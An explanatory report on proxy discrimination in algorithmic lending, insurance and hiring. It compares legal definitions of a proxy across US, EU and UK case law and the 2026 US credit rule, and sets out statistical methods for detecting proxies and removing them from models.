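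The tribunal banned the practice and set a conditional fine of €100,000 to enforce the ban. The company said it would appeal but did not. Finland's data-protection ombudsman later ruled against the company in a separate case about an upper age limit, which is described in the EDPB's *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices* (2019). The ombudsman found that age alone does not show whether people can or will pay, and that the automated process had ignored the applicant's finances.

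FIN-FSA (2024), Finland's financial supervisor, found that some other lenders still used gender or native language to assess credit risk, and that some did not adequately assess applicants' income or other finances. In April 2026 it said that, for the types of credit it had reviewed, lenders should at least check a national register for the applicant's income over the past 12 months and existing credit (FIN-FSA, 2026). According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a legal guide, Finnish law requires lenders to base creditworthiness checks on non-discriminatory information about income and finances. The guide adds that the consumer-credit rules were due to extend to most interest-free credit from 20 November 2026.

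## What counts as a proxy

A lender could respond to the Finnish ruling by deleting gender and first language from its scoring system, but the scores might hardly change, because first names, shopping habits and other neutral features can carry much of the same information. A feature that stands in for a protected attribute is called a proxy. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what makes a feature a proxy.

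Whether a feature counts as a proxy affects which defences are available. A lender that uses race has almost no defence, while one that uses a neutral feature with unequal effects can often justify it. If a court treats postcode as a proxy for race, the lender may have to defend its use of postcode as if it had used race. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, Hellman (2025) calls the protected attribute S, the feature that may be a proxy for it P, and the target T. Rival definitions of a proxy describe different connections between S, P and T.

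### Features chosen to reach a group

On the narrowest definition, P is a proxy for S only if the decision-maker chose P to select people with S. The classic example is redlining, in which American lenders refused to serve certain neighbourhoods because of their residents' race, even if the lenders' forms mentioned only an address.

The U.S. Supreme Court took this approach to the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979). Massachusetts gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil-service jobs at a time when 97.7 per cent of American veterans were men. The legislators could hardly have failed to foresee the effect on women, but the Court held that foresight was not enough for a violation. The legislators must have adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" it.

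Hellman objects that machine-learning models would almost never contain proxies on this definition, since a model has no intentions and its developers seldom tell it to look for them. The definition may also cover too much. A university might favour applicants whose parents did not go to college because it hopes to admit more Black and Latino students. Parental education would then count as a proxy, since the university chose this neutral feature for its connection with race, but American lawyers disagree about whether that makes the preference unlawful.

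### The 2026 credit rule

American credit regulation now uses a definition based on intention. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's amendments to Regulation B, published on 22 April 2026, took effect on 21 July. Under the old official comment, a neutral lending practice could be unlawful because of its effects, whatever the lender intended, unless it met a legitimate business need that no less unequal practice could meet as well. The new comment, in CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), permits neutral criteria unless they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and the lender designed or used them to favour or disadvantage particular groups.

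The wording closely follows a July 2025 memorandum by Attorney General Pam Bondi, which Hellman quotes. In it, Bondi warned universities and other recipients of federal money against criteria such as "lived experience" and geographic targeting. The phrase comes from a campaign against diversity programmes, and it fits predictive models less well because people design those programmes deliberately.

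Suppose a lender trains a model on past repayments, and the model learns to lower the scores of customers who send money abroad, most of whom are immigrants. Nobody designed the criterion to disadvantage people by national origin, so the lender appears safe under the new comment. Suppose an audit then reveals the pattern, and the lender keeps the model because it predicts well. Knowing about a disparity is still different from intending it, as Judge Lin held when she dismissed the intentional-discrimination claims against Workday. A claimant would have to show that the lender kept the feature because of whom it excluded. An audit report might help prove that, which gives a cautious lender a reason not to run an audit.

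The comment also covers intent to *advantage* people, so a lender that adds a neutral feature to approve more women might be at greater risk than one whose model excludes women by accident.

Many commenters on the proposal raised the problem of AI models, where intent is especially hard to prove. The CFPB replied that neutral policies can still be unlawful if they are proxies or pretexts for discrimination, and that liability for unequal effects could discourage lenders from using AI to expand access to credit. It said any remaining gap was Congress's choice. These answers do not help a borrower whom a model rejects because of a proxy that nobody chose. The CFPB also declined to confirm that lenders may estimate applicants' race or sex from other data to check their own compliance.

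The CFPB argues that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" protected attributes and has no language about effects. Its opponents can point out that the Supreme Court, in *Inclusive Communities*, read the Fair Housing Act as covering disparate impact, even though that Act's section on housing loans has no effects language either. The CFPB answers that the Court relied on neighbouring provisions with no counterpart in the credit statute. Greenberg Traurig consider it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading.

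The Fair Housing Act still applies to mortgages, and some state laws cover unequal effects in other lending, as the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, explains in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026). A mortgage applicant can therefore still challenge an accidental proxy under federal law. Someone who applies for a credit card or a car loan may have to rely on state law or persuade a court to reject the Bureau's interpretation. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued in Washington to overturn the rule. A second lawsuit followed in Massachusetts on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from NCLC, which represents the plaintiffs with the Legal Defense Fund.

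### Features that correspond exactly

European courts sometimes treat a neutral feature as the protected attribute itself, whatever the decision-maker intended. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre turned down the woman its selection committee considered the best candidate because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her maternity leave. The EU's Court of Justice held that this was direct sex discrimination, because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It made no difference that the centre's motive was financial, or that every other candidate was a woman.

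British courts look for an "exact correspondence" between the feature and the attribute. The leading case is *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). Mr and Mrs James, both 61, went to a council swimming pool that was free for people of state pension age. That age was 60 for women and 65 for men, so she got in free and he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners and had nothing against men, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly, because Mr James would have got in free but for his sex.

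Under the British test, everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, but the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it. For example, most women are not pregnant at any given time, and men over 65 swam free. In *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court instead looked at the people who were not disadvantaged. It allowed an employer to leave pregnancy out of its sickness benefits, reasoning that the people who were not pregnant included women as well as men. Congress reversed that result in 1978 by adding pregnancy to Title VII's definition of sex.

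Even *James* fits the British test only if the court compares people of the same age, since women under 60 also had to pay. Under that test, a criterion that disadvantages 999 women and one man does not correspond exactly with sex, so the decision-maker can try to justify it as indirect discrimination.

The EU's court has been more flexible. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, because anyone may have a religion or belief. But it held that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require a head covering. That ban would also apply to an employee wearing a large political badge, so it does not correspond exactly to religion. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), by contrast, the court refused to treat country of birth as equivalent to ethnic origin,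 after a Danish lender asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity.

### Capacity and use

Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turn these cases into a framework for challenging algorithms under EU law. A claimant would have to show two things:

- *Proxy capacity*: the feature, or a combination of features, has an "inextricable link" with the protected attribute.
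- *Proxy use*: the model applies it in a way that significantly influences the result and leaves the person worse off.

Face photographs can reveal skin colour, but a model trained on them doesn't necessarily use it. A feature can also play a part in the events leading to a decision without being the reason for it. In a British case, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would have kept her job if she had not been a woman, but the tribunal found that the reason was the break-up and that her sex was only part of the background.

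If both conditions hold, the decision-maker generally cannot justify the result. For example, a ride-hailing company could not defend an error-prone face-recognition check as the only practical way to protect passengers, although it might use that defence against a claim of indirect discrimination.

The framework also covers combinations of features. Suppose a school admitted only boys until 2000. Neither attendance at the school nor age alone reveals an applicant's sex, but a model that favours people who attended and are old enough to have left before 2000 favours only men. A developer could easily miss this, because each column looks harmless by itself. Weerts and colleagues expect courts to accept some combinations but cannot say how complicated these may be. Some limit is necessary because a model with many features can divide applicants into thousands of small cells, and in an evenly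 mixed pool, about one in 32 five-person cells would contain only women by chance.

It is harder to say what makes a link inextricable. Weerts and colleagues infer from the cases that direct discrimination requires a deterministic relationship between feature and attribute, while indirect discrimination requires only a statistical one. They reach this view by asking whether the feature would be different "but for" the attribute. Mr James would have reached pension age but for his sex, and a Muslim employee would not wear a headscarf but for her religion. However, a Black resident of a segregated city might equally say that she would live elsewhere but for her race, and the link between race and postcode is only statistical. The question therefore doesn't separate direct from indirect discrimination as cleanly as the framework requires.

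Philosophers have a more basic objection, which the paper acknowledges. Nobody can change a person's race while leaving the rest of that person's life alone, so it is unclear what the imagined comparison means. Defenders reply that such comparisons make an auditor state exactly what caused the bad result. Weerts and colleagues present their framework as a way to find warning signs. A model that passes may still discriminate directly in some other way.

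### Features that predict only through the group

Prince and Schwarcz (2020), two American law professors, define proxies by the source of their predictive power. In the summary given by Prince (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in Artificial Intelligence*, a neutral feature must disproportionately harm a protected group, and its usefulness must come from its correlation with the prohibited characteristic. In Hellman's reading, P would stop predicting T once one took account of S:

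p(T | S, P) = p(T | S).

Suppose 12 per cent of men and 8 per cent of women make a car-insurance claim each year. An insurer that may not use sex notices which customers shop at a men's clothing store. If 90 per cent of the store's customers and 40 per cent of other people are men, the claim rates are

store customers: 0.9 × 12% + 0.1 × 8% = 11.6%

everyone else: 0.4 × 12% + 0.6 × 8% = 9.6%.

Knowing that a customer shops at the store therefore helps the insurer predict claims. But men who shop there claim no more often than other men, and the same is true of women, so pricing by store is only a way to charge by sex. The definition also covers an insurer that is barred from using genetic tests but raises prices for members of an online support group for people with a genetic disease.

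Weerts and colleagues read the definition causally, so the protected attribute must affect the target, directly or through something the model cannot observe. If educated people use a wider vocabulary and are less often religious, a hiring model that rewards vocabulary will disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary is not a proxy for religion in this case, because it predicts qualifications through education.

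Hellman's counterexample is a bank whose model uses postcode, with no information on race, and so turns away many Black and Latino borrowers. Postcode also reflects wealth and income, so it would still help to predict repayment among people of the same race. It is therefore not a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition, although many people consider it the standard example of one. Most features in real data have at least a little predictive power of their own, so a strict reading of the definition would leave few proxies. A looser reading could require only that *most* of a feature's predictive power come from the group, but this needs a threshold that the definition doesn't supply.

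A historical definition handles postcode better. Hellman once proposed, and then criticised, the view that P is a proxy if past injustice explains its correlation with S. Gabrielle Johnson argues for a version in which the explanation must start with discrimination against the group, and P can still be a proxy if no correlation remains today. Postcode qualifies because segregation explains its correlation with race. The genetic support group does not, because people with an inherited disease would seek each other's company even in a society that had always treated them well.

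### Strongly correlated features

Under the broadest definition, a proxy is any feature that correlates strongly with a protected attribute. An auditor can apply this definition without knowing what anyone intended or why the feature predicts the target, and it covers both postcode and the men's clothing store. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests a graded version, in which lawmakers would gradually develop caps on "permissible proxy power" as courts and developers learn more about particular variables.

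The definition also covers features with an obvious lawful purpose. Lifting strength correlates strongly with sex, but a furniture-removal firm has good reason to test it. A court would ask whether the job requires as much strength as the test does, rather than treat the test as a rule against women.

American disparate-treatment law is far from this definition. Older workers have usually served longer, so pension status would probably be a proxy for age under the correlation test. But in *Hazen Paper*, the case of the man fired shortly before his pension vested, the Supreme Court called age and years of service "analytically distinct".

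The other definitions mostly agree with the Court. Pension status did not correspond exactly with age. It was also useful for its own sake, because the company apparently wanted to avoid paying a pension, and an employee's pension status determines that cost whatever his age. On intention, the Court left open the possibility of age discrimination where an employer targets people close to a pension because it assumes they are old. It also did not decide the case of a pension that vests at a certain age. Such a pension would resemble the one in *James*, where sex was part of the rule for who counted as a pensioner.

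### Hellman's answer

Hellman concludes that each definition describes a way people use the word, and that no further fact about proxies will show which is correct. The useful question is when a decision based on P should be treated *as if* it were based on S. When it should, the decision-maker must meet the higher standard of justification that applies to S, though the decision may still be lawful. This approach also makes some disputes unnecessary. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court need not decide whether using a wheelchair is part of being disabled or a proxy for it.

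Her question depends on two others. The first is what counts as discrimination. Suppose Jack sincerely tries to ignore race but unconsciously rates a candidate, Jamal, as less qualified because he is Black, and hires someone else. If discrimination requires that Jack himself acted on race as a reason, he has not discriminated, and likewise only deliberately chosen features can be proxies. If race only has to cause the decision, he has discriminated, and a model can use proxies too.

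The other question is why the law protects some attributes and not others. Hellman thinks that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to express contempt for them. On this view, a feature is a proxy if the attribute helped to cause the result and using the feature expresses much the same thing. She discusses a hiring model that marked down graduates of Wellesley and Smith. People know these as women's colleges, so excluding their graduates sends nearly the same message as excluding women. Postcode is a closer case, but the history of redlining makes it a plausible proxy for race. A preference for students whose parents did not attend college is not a proxy, even if a university adopts it to increase racial diversity.

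This account explains why using women's colleges as a proxy seems worse than using postcode, but it relies on public meaning, which people disagree about and an auditor cannot determine from a dataset. It is also weakest for the proxies most typical of machine learning. A model might infer sex from fifty small details of how people type and shop. Nobody would recognise the combination, so using it expresses nothing, yet the women it rejects are no better off than the Wellesley graduates. The causal condition would not narrow the set of proxies much either, since Hellman accepts that even income may be causally related to race.

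### A women's football club

Suppose the electrician employer's model also reads CVs and takes points off applicants who mention a women's football club. The employer has 1,000 applicants, half of them women. Ten women and no men mention such a club. The developers trained the model on supervisors' ratings and never told it to look for clubs.

| Definition | Is club membership a proxy for sex? |
|---|---|
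| Chosen to reach a group (including the 2026 credit rule's wording) | No, unless someone selected or kept the feature in order to exclude women |
| Exact correspondence | Yes, because everyone who loses points for it is a woman |
| Predicts only through the group | Yes, if members get the same ratings as other women; no, if they get lower ones |
| Strong correlation | No, on the usual measure |
| Hellman | Yes, for the same reason as the women's colleges |

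Club membership has a correlation of only 0.10 with being a woman, even though everyone in this pool who mentions a club is a woman. The usual coefficient is low because it also takes account of the 490 women who mention no club. An auditor who screened out features with a correlation above 0.5 would keep this one.

Prince and Schwarcz's definition requires an explanation of why membership predicts poor ratings. If supervisors mark all women down, the model may be using club membership to identify women. If players often refuse emergency calls on match days, membership provides information about availability that sex does not. The auditor would have to compare the ratings of club members with those of other women, and would need many more than ten members to tell the two explanations apart.

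Under the framework of Weerts and colleagues, the employee or her lawyer would delete the word "women's" from the CV and run the model again. If the score rises enough to earn her an interview, she has good evidence of proxy use. But suppose an eleventh applicant, a man, writes that he coaches the women's team, and the model lowers his score too. On a literal reading of the British test, the correspondence is no longer exact, although nothing has changed for the ten women.

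A model could also give *extra* points for playing in a men's football club. Only men would benefit, but men who don't play would be disadvantaged along with women. A British court would probably classify the rule as indirect discrimination, which the employer could try to justify.

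## How proxies are measured in data

Deleting the column for sex can fail to hide sex even if no other column is a strong proxy, because many weak proxies can predict it accurately when combined. Suppose 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men have a certain trait, such as a short commute. Guessing sex from that trait alone is right 60 per cent of the time. With 25 such traits that are independent within each sex, guessing "woman" for everyone who has at least 13 of them is right about 85 per cent of the time. With 101 traits, the same majority rule is right about 98 per cent of the time.

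This calculation assumes that the traits are unrelated among people of the same sex. Real features overlap, so each adds less, but combining them can still produce a stronger proxy. In *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) trained a model to predict violent crime in 1,994 American communities from 90 variables, none of which measured race directly. Their protected attribute was the difference between the Black and white shares of a community's population. The best single variable had a squared correlation of 0.73 with this difference, and a weighted combination of 58 variables reached 0.85.

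If sex helps to predict the target and the developer has deleted it, a model fitted to past cases gives extra weight to features that carry the same information, even if nobody instructs it to.

### Correlation and guessing

The simplest measure of how closely a single feature tracks the protected attribute is the correlation between them, but correlation measures only straight-line relationships. In a hypothetical pool of applicants, every woman has an employment gap of 12 months, half the men have no gap, and the other half have gaps of 24 months. The correlation between gap length and sex is zero, although everyone's sex can be determined from the gap.

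An auditor can instead train a second model to guess the attribute from the feature, or from all the features at once. Accuracy is a poor measure of this model when the group is small. If the group makes up 3 per cent of the population, a model that never guesses "member" is right 97 per cent of the time. Auditors therefore often use the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the second model scores a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means the model scores every member above every non-member.

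The AUC is still an average over everybody, so it misses features that reveal a lot about a few people. In the earlier pool of 1,000 applicants, half of them women, ten women and no men mentioned a women's football club. The AUC for guessing sex from club membership is only 0.51, because membership hardly helps with the other 990 applicants.

### Mutual information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the attribute, whatever the shape of the relationship. For a feature X and an attribute Z,

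I(X; Z) = Σ p(x, z) log₂ [p(x, z) / (p(x) p(z))],

where p(x, z) is the share of people with each combination of values. The formula compares that share with the one expected if X and Z were unrelated. Suppose that half of all applicants are women, and that 60 per cent of women and 20 per cent of men have an employment gap:

| Applicants | Actual share | Share if unrelated | Contribution (bits) |
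|---|---|---|---|
| Women with a gap | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.175 |
| Men with a gap | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.100 |
| Women without a gap | 0.20 | 0.30 | −0.117 |
| Men without a gap | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.166 |

The contributions add up to about 0.12 bits. An applicant's sex carries one bit of information here, as a coin toss does, so the gap provides about 12 per cent of that information.

Mutual information would detect the 12-month gaps that correlation missed. It is harder to calculate for continuous features because the auditor has to estimate their whole probability distribution. Pelegrina, Couceiro and Duarte (2023) consider this estimation impractical in most cases. In *A Statistical Approach to Detect Sensitive Features in a Group Fairness Setting*, they instead use a measure based on how similar people's values are. But they apply it to each feature and the *outcome*, so it finds features that matter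 for prediction, not ones that reveal race or sex.

Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination*, wants lawmakers to presume that a system is discriminatory if its classifications share more than a set amount of mutual information with a protected characteristic, a limit modelled on the four-fifths rule. A claimant would not need to isolate one feature, which is a real advantage over existing law. However, the test measures unequal results in the system's output, so it would also flag a removal firm's strength test. It also would not match the four-fifths rule. If an employer selects 60 per cent of men and 48 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.8 and the mutual information is about 0.010 bits. At selection rates of 10 and 8 per cent, the ratio is the same but the mutual information is only 0.0009 bits.

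### Association and influence

A feature can reveal a person's race without affecting the decision. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) therefore look for intermediate results in a model that are closely associated with the protected attribute and that often change the decision when altered.

For association, they divide mutual information by the total uncertainty about the result and the attribute together, H(X, Z):

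association = I(X; Z) / H(X, Z).

This measure runs from 0 to 1, and the employment gap in the table scores 0.07. It reaches 1 only if the feature and the protected attribute perfectly predict each other. Datta and colleagues chose a two-way measure because a large enough set of inputs can together predict almost any attribute, so a ban on one-way prediction would rule out most machine-learning models. Suppose a bank lends only in two ZIP codes, one mostly white and one mostly Black. An applicant's ZIP code predicts race, but the bank's rule considers only whether the applicant lives in either of the two, which doesn't predict race, so the rule isn't a proxy.

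For influence, they replace a person's intermediate result with that of someone chosen at random:

influence = Pr(decision with own result ≠ decision with the other person's result).

An auditor who looks only at decisions can miss a proxy. In one example, half the people in every area want a loan. A bank offers loans to the people who want them in mostly white ZIP codes and to the people who don't in mostly Black ones. Half of each racial group gets an offer, so comparing offer rates shows no disparity. The proxy is a step inside the bank's program that sorts people by ZIP code along racial lines and changes who gets an offer.

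Datta and colleagues tested the method on about 48,000 census records, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as approval for a loan. They deleted gender and trained a decision tree, which split first on "relationship", a column whose values include "husband" and "wife". Their repair program replaces parts of a tree with constants, making the change that reduces accuracy least. It kept the relationship split but simplified a later split on education, which greatly reduced the relationship split's influence.

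A person has to judge whether each proxy the method finds is acceptable. In a small Japanese credit dataset, for example, the tree first split on joblessness, which was associated with gender, though a lender might be able to justify using it. The method also requires access to the model's code, and it can give different results for two programs that make identical decisions but are written differently. A programmer can therefore deliberately hide a proxy.

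The method of Yeom and colleagues is limited to linear models but can find proxies spread over many features. They consider every combination P that includes all, part or none of each term in the model. If Ŷ is the model's prediction, then

association = Cov(P, Z)² / (Var(P) Var(Z)) and influence = Var(P) / Var(Ŷ).

A model component P is a proxy if its association with the protected attribute and its influence on the model's decisions both exceed chosen thresholds. An auditor may also exempt one feature that has a good justification, which is close to treating that feature as legally grounded.

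The exemption made a difference in one of the two tests. That test approximated a Chicago police model that scored people's risk of involvement in a shooting, using records on 290,085 people. Proxies for race were weak, and exempting gang membership removed the strongest of them. This result is reassuring only if the police recorded gang membership equally accurately for Black and white people. In the other test, which modeled community crime rates, exempting any single variable changed little because other variables carried nearly the same information.

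### Averaging the attribute out

Once an auditor has found a proxy, deleting it may waste useful information. Smoking may reveal something about a customer's sex, but it also affects health. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a way to keep the second kind of information without the first. In a linear model, the developer first includes the protected attribute s, so that the weight on each other feature x reflects differences among people of the same sex. The developer then replaces everyone's s with the population average, s̄:

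prediction = a + bx + cs̄.

Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *Discrimination-free insurance pricing*, extend this to any statistical model. Let μ(x, d) be the expected claims of a customer with features x and protected attribute d. A model that ignores d in effect charges

μ(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P(d | x),

where P(d | x) is the chance that someone with those features belongs to group d. This is how information about sex gets back in. The discrimination-free price uses the same weights for everybody:

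h(x) = Σ μ(x, d) P*(d),

where P*(d) is usually each group's share of all customers.

Their example has 589 units of health cover, 264 for women and 325 for men. Women make up 85 per cent of the smokers but only 30 per cent of the non-smokers. Claims per 100 units, and the prices that follow from them, are:

| | Women's claims | Men's claims | Price ignoring sex | Price with sex averaged out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
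| Smokers | 24.1 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 20.0 |
| Non-smokers | 21.4 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 18.4 |

An insurer that ignores sex charges smokers 30 per cent more than non-smokers, mostly because smokers are mainly women, who claim more. Averaging sex out reduces the surcharge to 9 per cent. In the earlier example of the men's clothing store, the surcharge for shopping there would disappear, because the store's customers claim no more often than other people of the same sex.

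In the example, the new prices raise 110.8, slightly less than the 112 needed to cover claims. The insurer can correct this by adjusting the weights, here by counting women as about 48 per cent of customers instead of 45. Lindholm and colleagues say that Pope and Sydnor's procedure is essentially the same as theirs but did not address this shortfall.

Average prices can still differ between groups. In the example, women pay about 4 per cent more than men on average because more of them smoke, compared with 13 per cent more when the insurer ignores sex. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (2022) makes the general point that a price can be free of proxy discrimination and still fail the usual tests of equality between groups. The method removes the part of smoking's effect on prices that comes from its correlation with sex, but someone still has to decide whether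 smoking is a fair basis for prices.

The same researchers have since turned the idea into an audit measure. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-based measures of discrimination in insurance pricing*, compare an insurer's actual prices, π(x), with the closest prices that avoid proxy discrimination:

PD = min E[(π(x) − c − Σ μ(x, d) v_d)²] / Var(π(x)),

where c is any constant and the weights v_d are between 0 and 1 and add up to at most 1. The result runs from 0, for no proxy discrimination, to 1. The prices that ignore sex in the smoking example score about 0.25. An auditor can also divide the score among features to see which contribute most.

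Lindholm and colleagues found substantial proxy discrimination affecting one ethnic group in real insurance data. City, University of London's *Insurers and regulators must stamp out discrimination in insurance pricing* (2023) describes an earlier analysis of motor insurance, which found that standard models would overcharge young members of one ethnic minority.

One option Prince and Schwarcz give lawmakers is to require models that isolate the predictive power of permitted features. The main practical difficulty is that the developer needs customers' protected attributes to fit the model, though not to price a new customer. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) adapts the method to cases where customers keep that information private.

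### Proxy capacity

Weerts and colleagues used "proxy capacity" for a feature's ability to reveal a protected attribute. A researcher at the online lending company Upstart has proposed a way to measure and reduce it. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, divides a feature into values or ranges, finds the group's share of the people in each, and takes the highest share as the feature's capacity. A feature is a proxy if that share reaches a threshold

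T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where π is the group's share of the whole population and B is how many times more common a value must be among members than among other people. With B set at 19, the threshold is 95 per cent for a group that makes up half the population and about 37 per cent for one that makes up 3 per cent. Applying the 95 per cent threshold to the smaller group would require a value about 614 times more common among its members.

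The test performed well in simulations where one narrow range of a feature revealed group membership. In the strongest case, the highest share was 91 per cent but the correlation was only 0.02. In the census data that Datta and colleagues used, Sharma found that "husband" and "wife" were proxies for sex, and that several countries of birth were proxies for being Asian or Pacific Islander. Birth in the United States scored higher on mutual information than any of those countries, because it is common and usually indicates that someone is *not* in the group.

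To reduce a feature's capacity, Sharma trains another model, an "adjuster", that calculates a correction from the person's other features and adds it to the original value. Training lowers the highest group share and penalises large corrections. The test on real data used Californian census records from 2018 and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. People without a high-school diploma were disproportionately from a group recorded as "some other race", which made up about 12 per cent of the population. Adjusting education gave these results with a neural network:

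| Education feature | Highest group share | AUC gained over removing education |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29% | 0.010 |
| Random noise added | 26% | 0.001 |
| Moderate adjustment | 16% | 0.008 |
| Strong adjustment | 14% | 0.005 |
| Removed | 11% | 0 |

The moderate adjustment kept about three-quarters of the accuracy that education added, and it was much better than random noise. But it changes the meaning of the feature. Two applicants with the same diploma can have different education values in the model because their other features differ, which a lender might struggle to explain to them.

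The method also treats one feature at a time, so combinations of features can still reveal the group. Sharma acknowledges this and doesn't claim that an adjusted feature complies with the law. Upstart funded the work and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

### Where to set the threshold

Education counted as a proxy in that test only because Sharma set B at 3, which put the threshold at 28 per cent. Of the people without a diploma, 29 per cent belonged to the group being tested, and most belonged to other groups. With B at 19, the value used on the other census data, the threshold would have been about 72 per cent, and education would not have come close to counting as a proxy.

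Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05 for either association or influence. Their measure of association is a squared correlation, so 0.05 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.22. According to interviews that Sharma cites, some lenders keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, and practitioners complain that regulators have given them no concrete metrics.

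Sharma suggests judging new features against ones that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This would make a lender's decisions more consistent, but any mistake in accepting the earlier features would carry over to the new ones.

Small samples are another problem, because the highest share in a long list of values may be high by chance. Sharma therefore recommends comparing a cautious lower estimate of the share with the threshold. All ten applicants who mentioned the women's football club were women, but the lower estimate is about 83 per cent, below the 95 per cent threshold. It would exceed the threshold if about forty applicants mentioned the club and all were women. A small employer may thus be unable to detect a proxy with this test even when it is obvious to anyone who reads the CVs.

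### When features are logically linked

Some features are linked by definition as well as statistically, as maternity leave and sex are. Cooper and Bousdira (2026) show in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* that such links can make a fair model look unfair and an unfair one look fair.

Suppose an employer uses a program that pays a bonus to anyone who has met their goals and is either female or not pregnant. If only women can be pregnant, everyone meets the second condition, so the bonus depends only on meeting goals. But if an auditor takes a pregnant woman who met her goals and changes only her sex, the program refuses the bonus to the hypothetical pregnant man, and the test wrongly suggests that sex affects who gets the bonus.

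Now suppose the employer pays the bonus only to men, and the law allows only women to take a three-month parental leave. An auditor investigating why a woman who took the leave was refused can't find a man with the same record, so no valid comparison can show that her sex was the reason.

Cooper and Bousdira suggest explaining a decision by a minimal set of facts that guarantees it among people who could really exist. They consider the decision fair if at least one such explanation contains no protected feature. This gives the right answer in both examples. However, if an employer refused the bonus to everyone who had taken maternity leave, the leave alone would explain the decision, and the employer would pass unless the auditor had listed maternity leave as protected. Yet refusing women for that reason is close to what the EU's Court of Justice called direct discrimination in *Dekker*.

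Impossible combinations of attributes are also a problem for the averaging methods. To average sex out of a prediction for someone who has taken maternity leave, the developer needs an estimate for men who have taken it, but cannot get one from the data.

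## Features whose legitimacy is disputed

Some common inputs are especially hard to classify as legitimate or not: postcode, credit history, criminal record, employment gaps, and language or place of birth. Each has some lawful use but is more common or more damaging in some protected groups than in others.

### Postcode

A postcode carries information about terrain, theft, travel time, schools, wealth and race. Its use is easy to defend in flood insurance, because terrain affects flood risk, but harder to defend in car insurance. Citizens Advice, a British charity, reported in 2022 that drivers in postcodes where most residents were people of colour paid at least £280 a year more for cover. Insurers do not ask about ethnicity, and they can argue that theft and accidents cost more in some areas regardless of who is driving. A careful driver in such an area can object that they could lower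 their premium only by moving house.

Employers usually defend the use of postcode as a measure of travel. *Civil Rights, Big Data, and Our Algorithmic Future* (2014), a report by the consultants Robinson and Yu, describes how Xerox found that call-centre staff with shorter commutes stayed longer. The company still left commuting out of its hiring scores, because including it could disadvantage applicants from minority neighbourhoods. The economist David Phillips (2020) sent fictional applications to low-wage employers in Washington, DC. Applicants who lived far from the job got 14 per cent fewer callbacks than those nearby, but at a given distance the wealth of the neighbourhood made no difference. These employers seem to have been concerned about the commute itself. The penalty still falls more heavily on the city's Black applicants, because segregation has left them farther from the jobs.

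Since 1 January 2026, the Illinois Human Rights Act has barred employers from using zip codes "as a proxy for protected classes" in hiring, promotion, dismissal and other employment decisions. The Act does not define "proxy", so the scope of the ban depends on how that disputed word is interpreted. The electrician employer may use zip codes to estimate travel time if a proxy is a feature that someone chose in order to reach a group, but not if it is any feature that correlates strongly with race, at least in a segregated city.

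### Credit history

Lenders have a strong case for using credit history, since it records whether the applicant repaid earlier debts. But in *Credit Access in the United States* (2025), Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues linked credit files to census and tax records and found that Black Americans already had much lower scores than white Americans by age 25.

They also tested the scores for bias and got opposite answers from two reasonable tests. Among people with the same score, Black borrowers later fell behind on payments more often, so the score understated their risk. Among people who went on to repay, Black borrowers had received lower scores. An invented example shows how both can be true:

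| | High score | Default rate, high score | Default rate, low score | Repayers who had a high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (100 people) | 80 | 5% | 30% | 76 of 90 (84%) |
| Group B (100 people) | 50 | 8% | 36% | 46 of 78 (59%) |

A lender can cite the default rates to deny that the score is unfair to group B, but a reliable borrower in that group can object that she is much more likely to have a low score than a reliable borrower in group A, as the last column shows.

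Credit scores may also be less informative for some groups. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, found that American scores predict default less precisely for minority and low-income applicants, mainly because their credit files contain less information. A lender could reduce this problem by collecting more data, such as rent payments, while still using credit history.

Credit history is more contentious outside lending. Most American states let car insurers use it, but California, Massachusetts and Hawaii do not. A 2007 Federal Trade Commission study found that adding a credit-based score raised Black customers' predicted risk by an average of 10 per cent. With race, ethnicity and income held constant, the increase was 8.9 per cent. So the score mostly predicted claims among similar customers of the same race, and only about a tenth of the increase came from its acting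 as a proxy for those characteristics. Nobody has fully explained why people who miss card payments make more insurance claims, which is a problem for anyone who thinks a legitimate feature needs a causal explanation.

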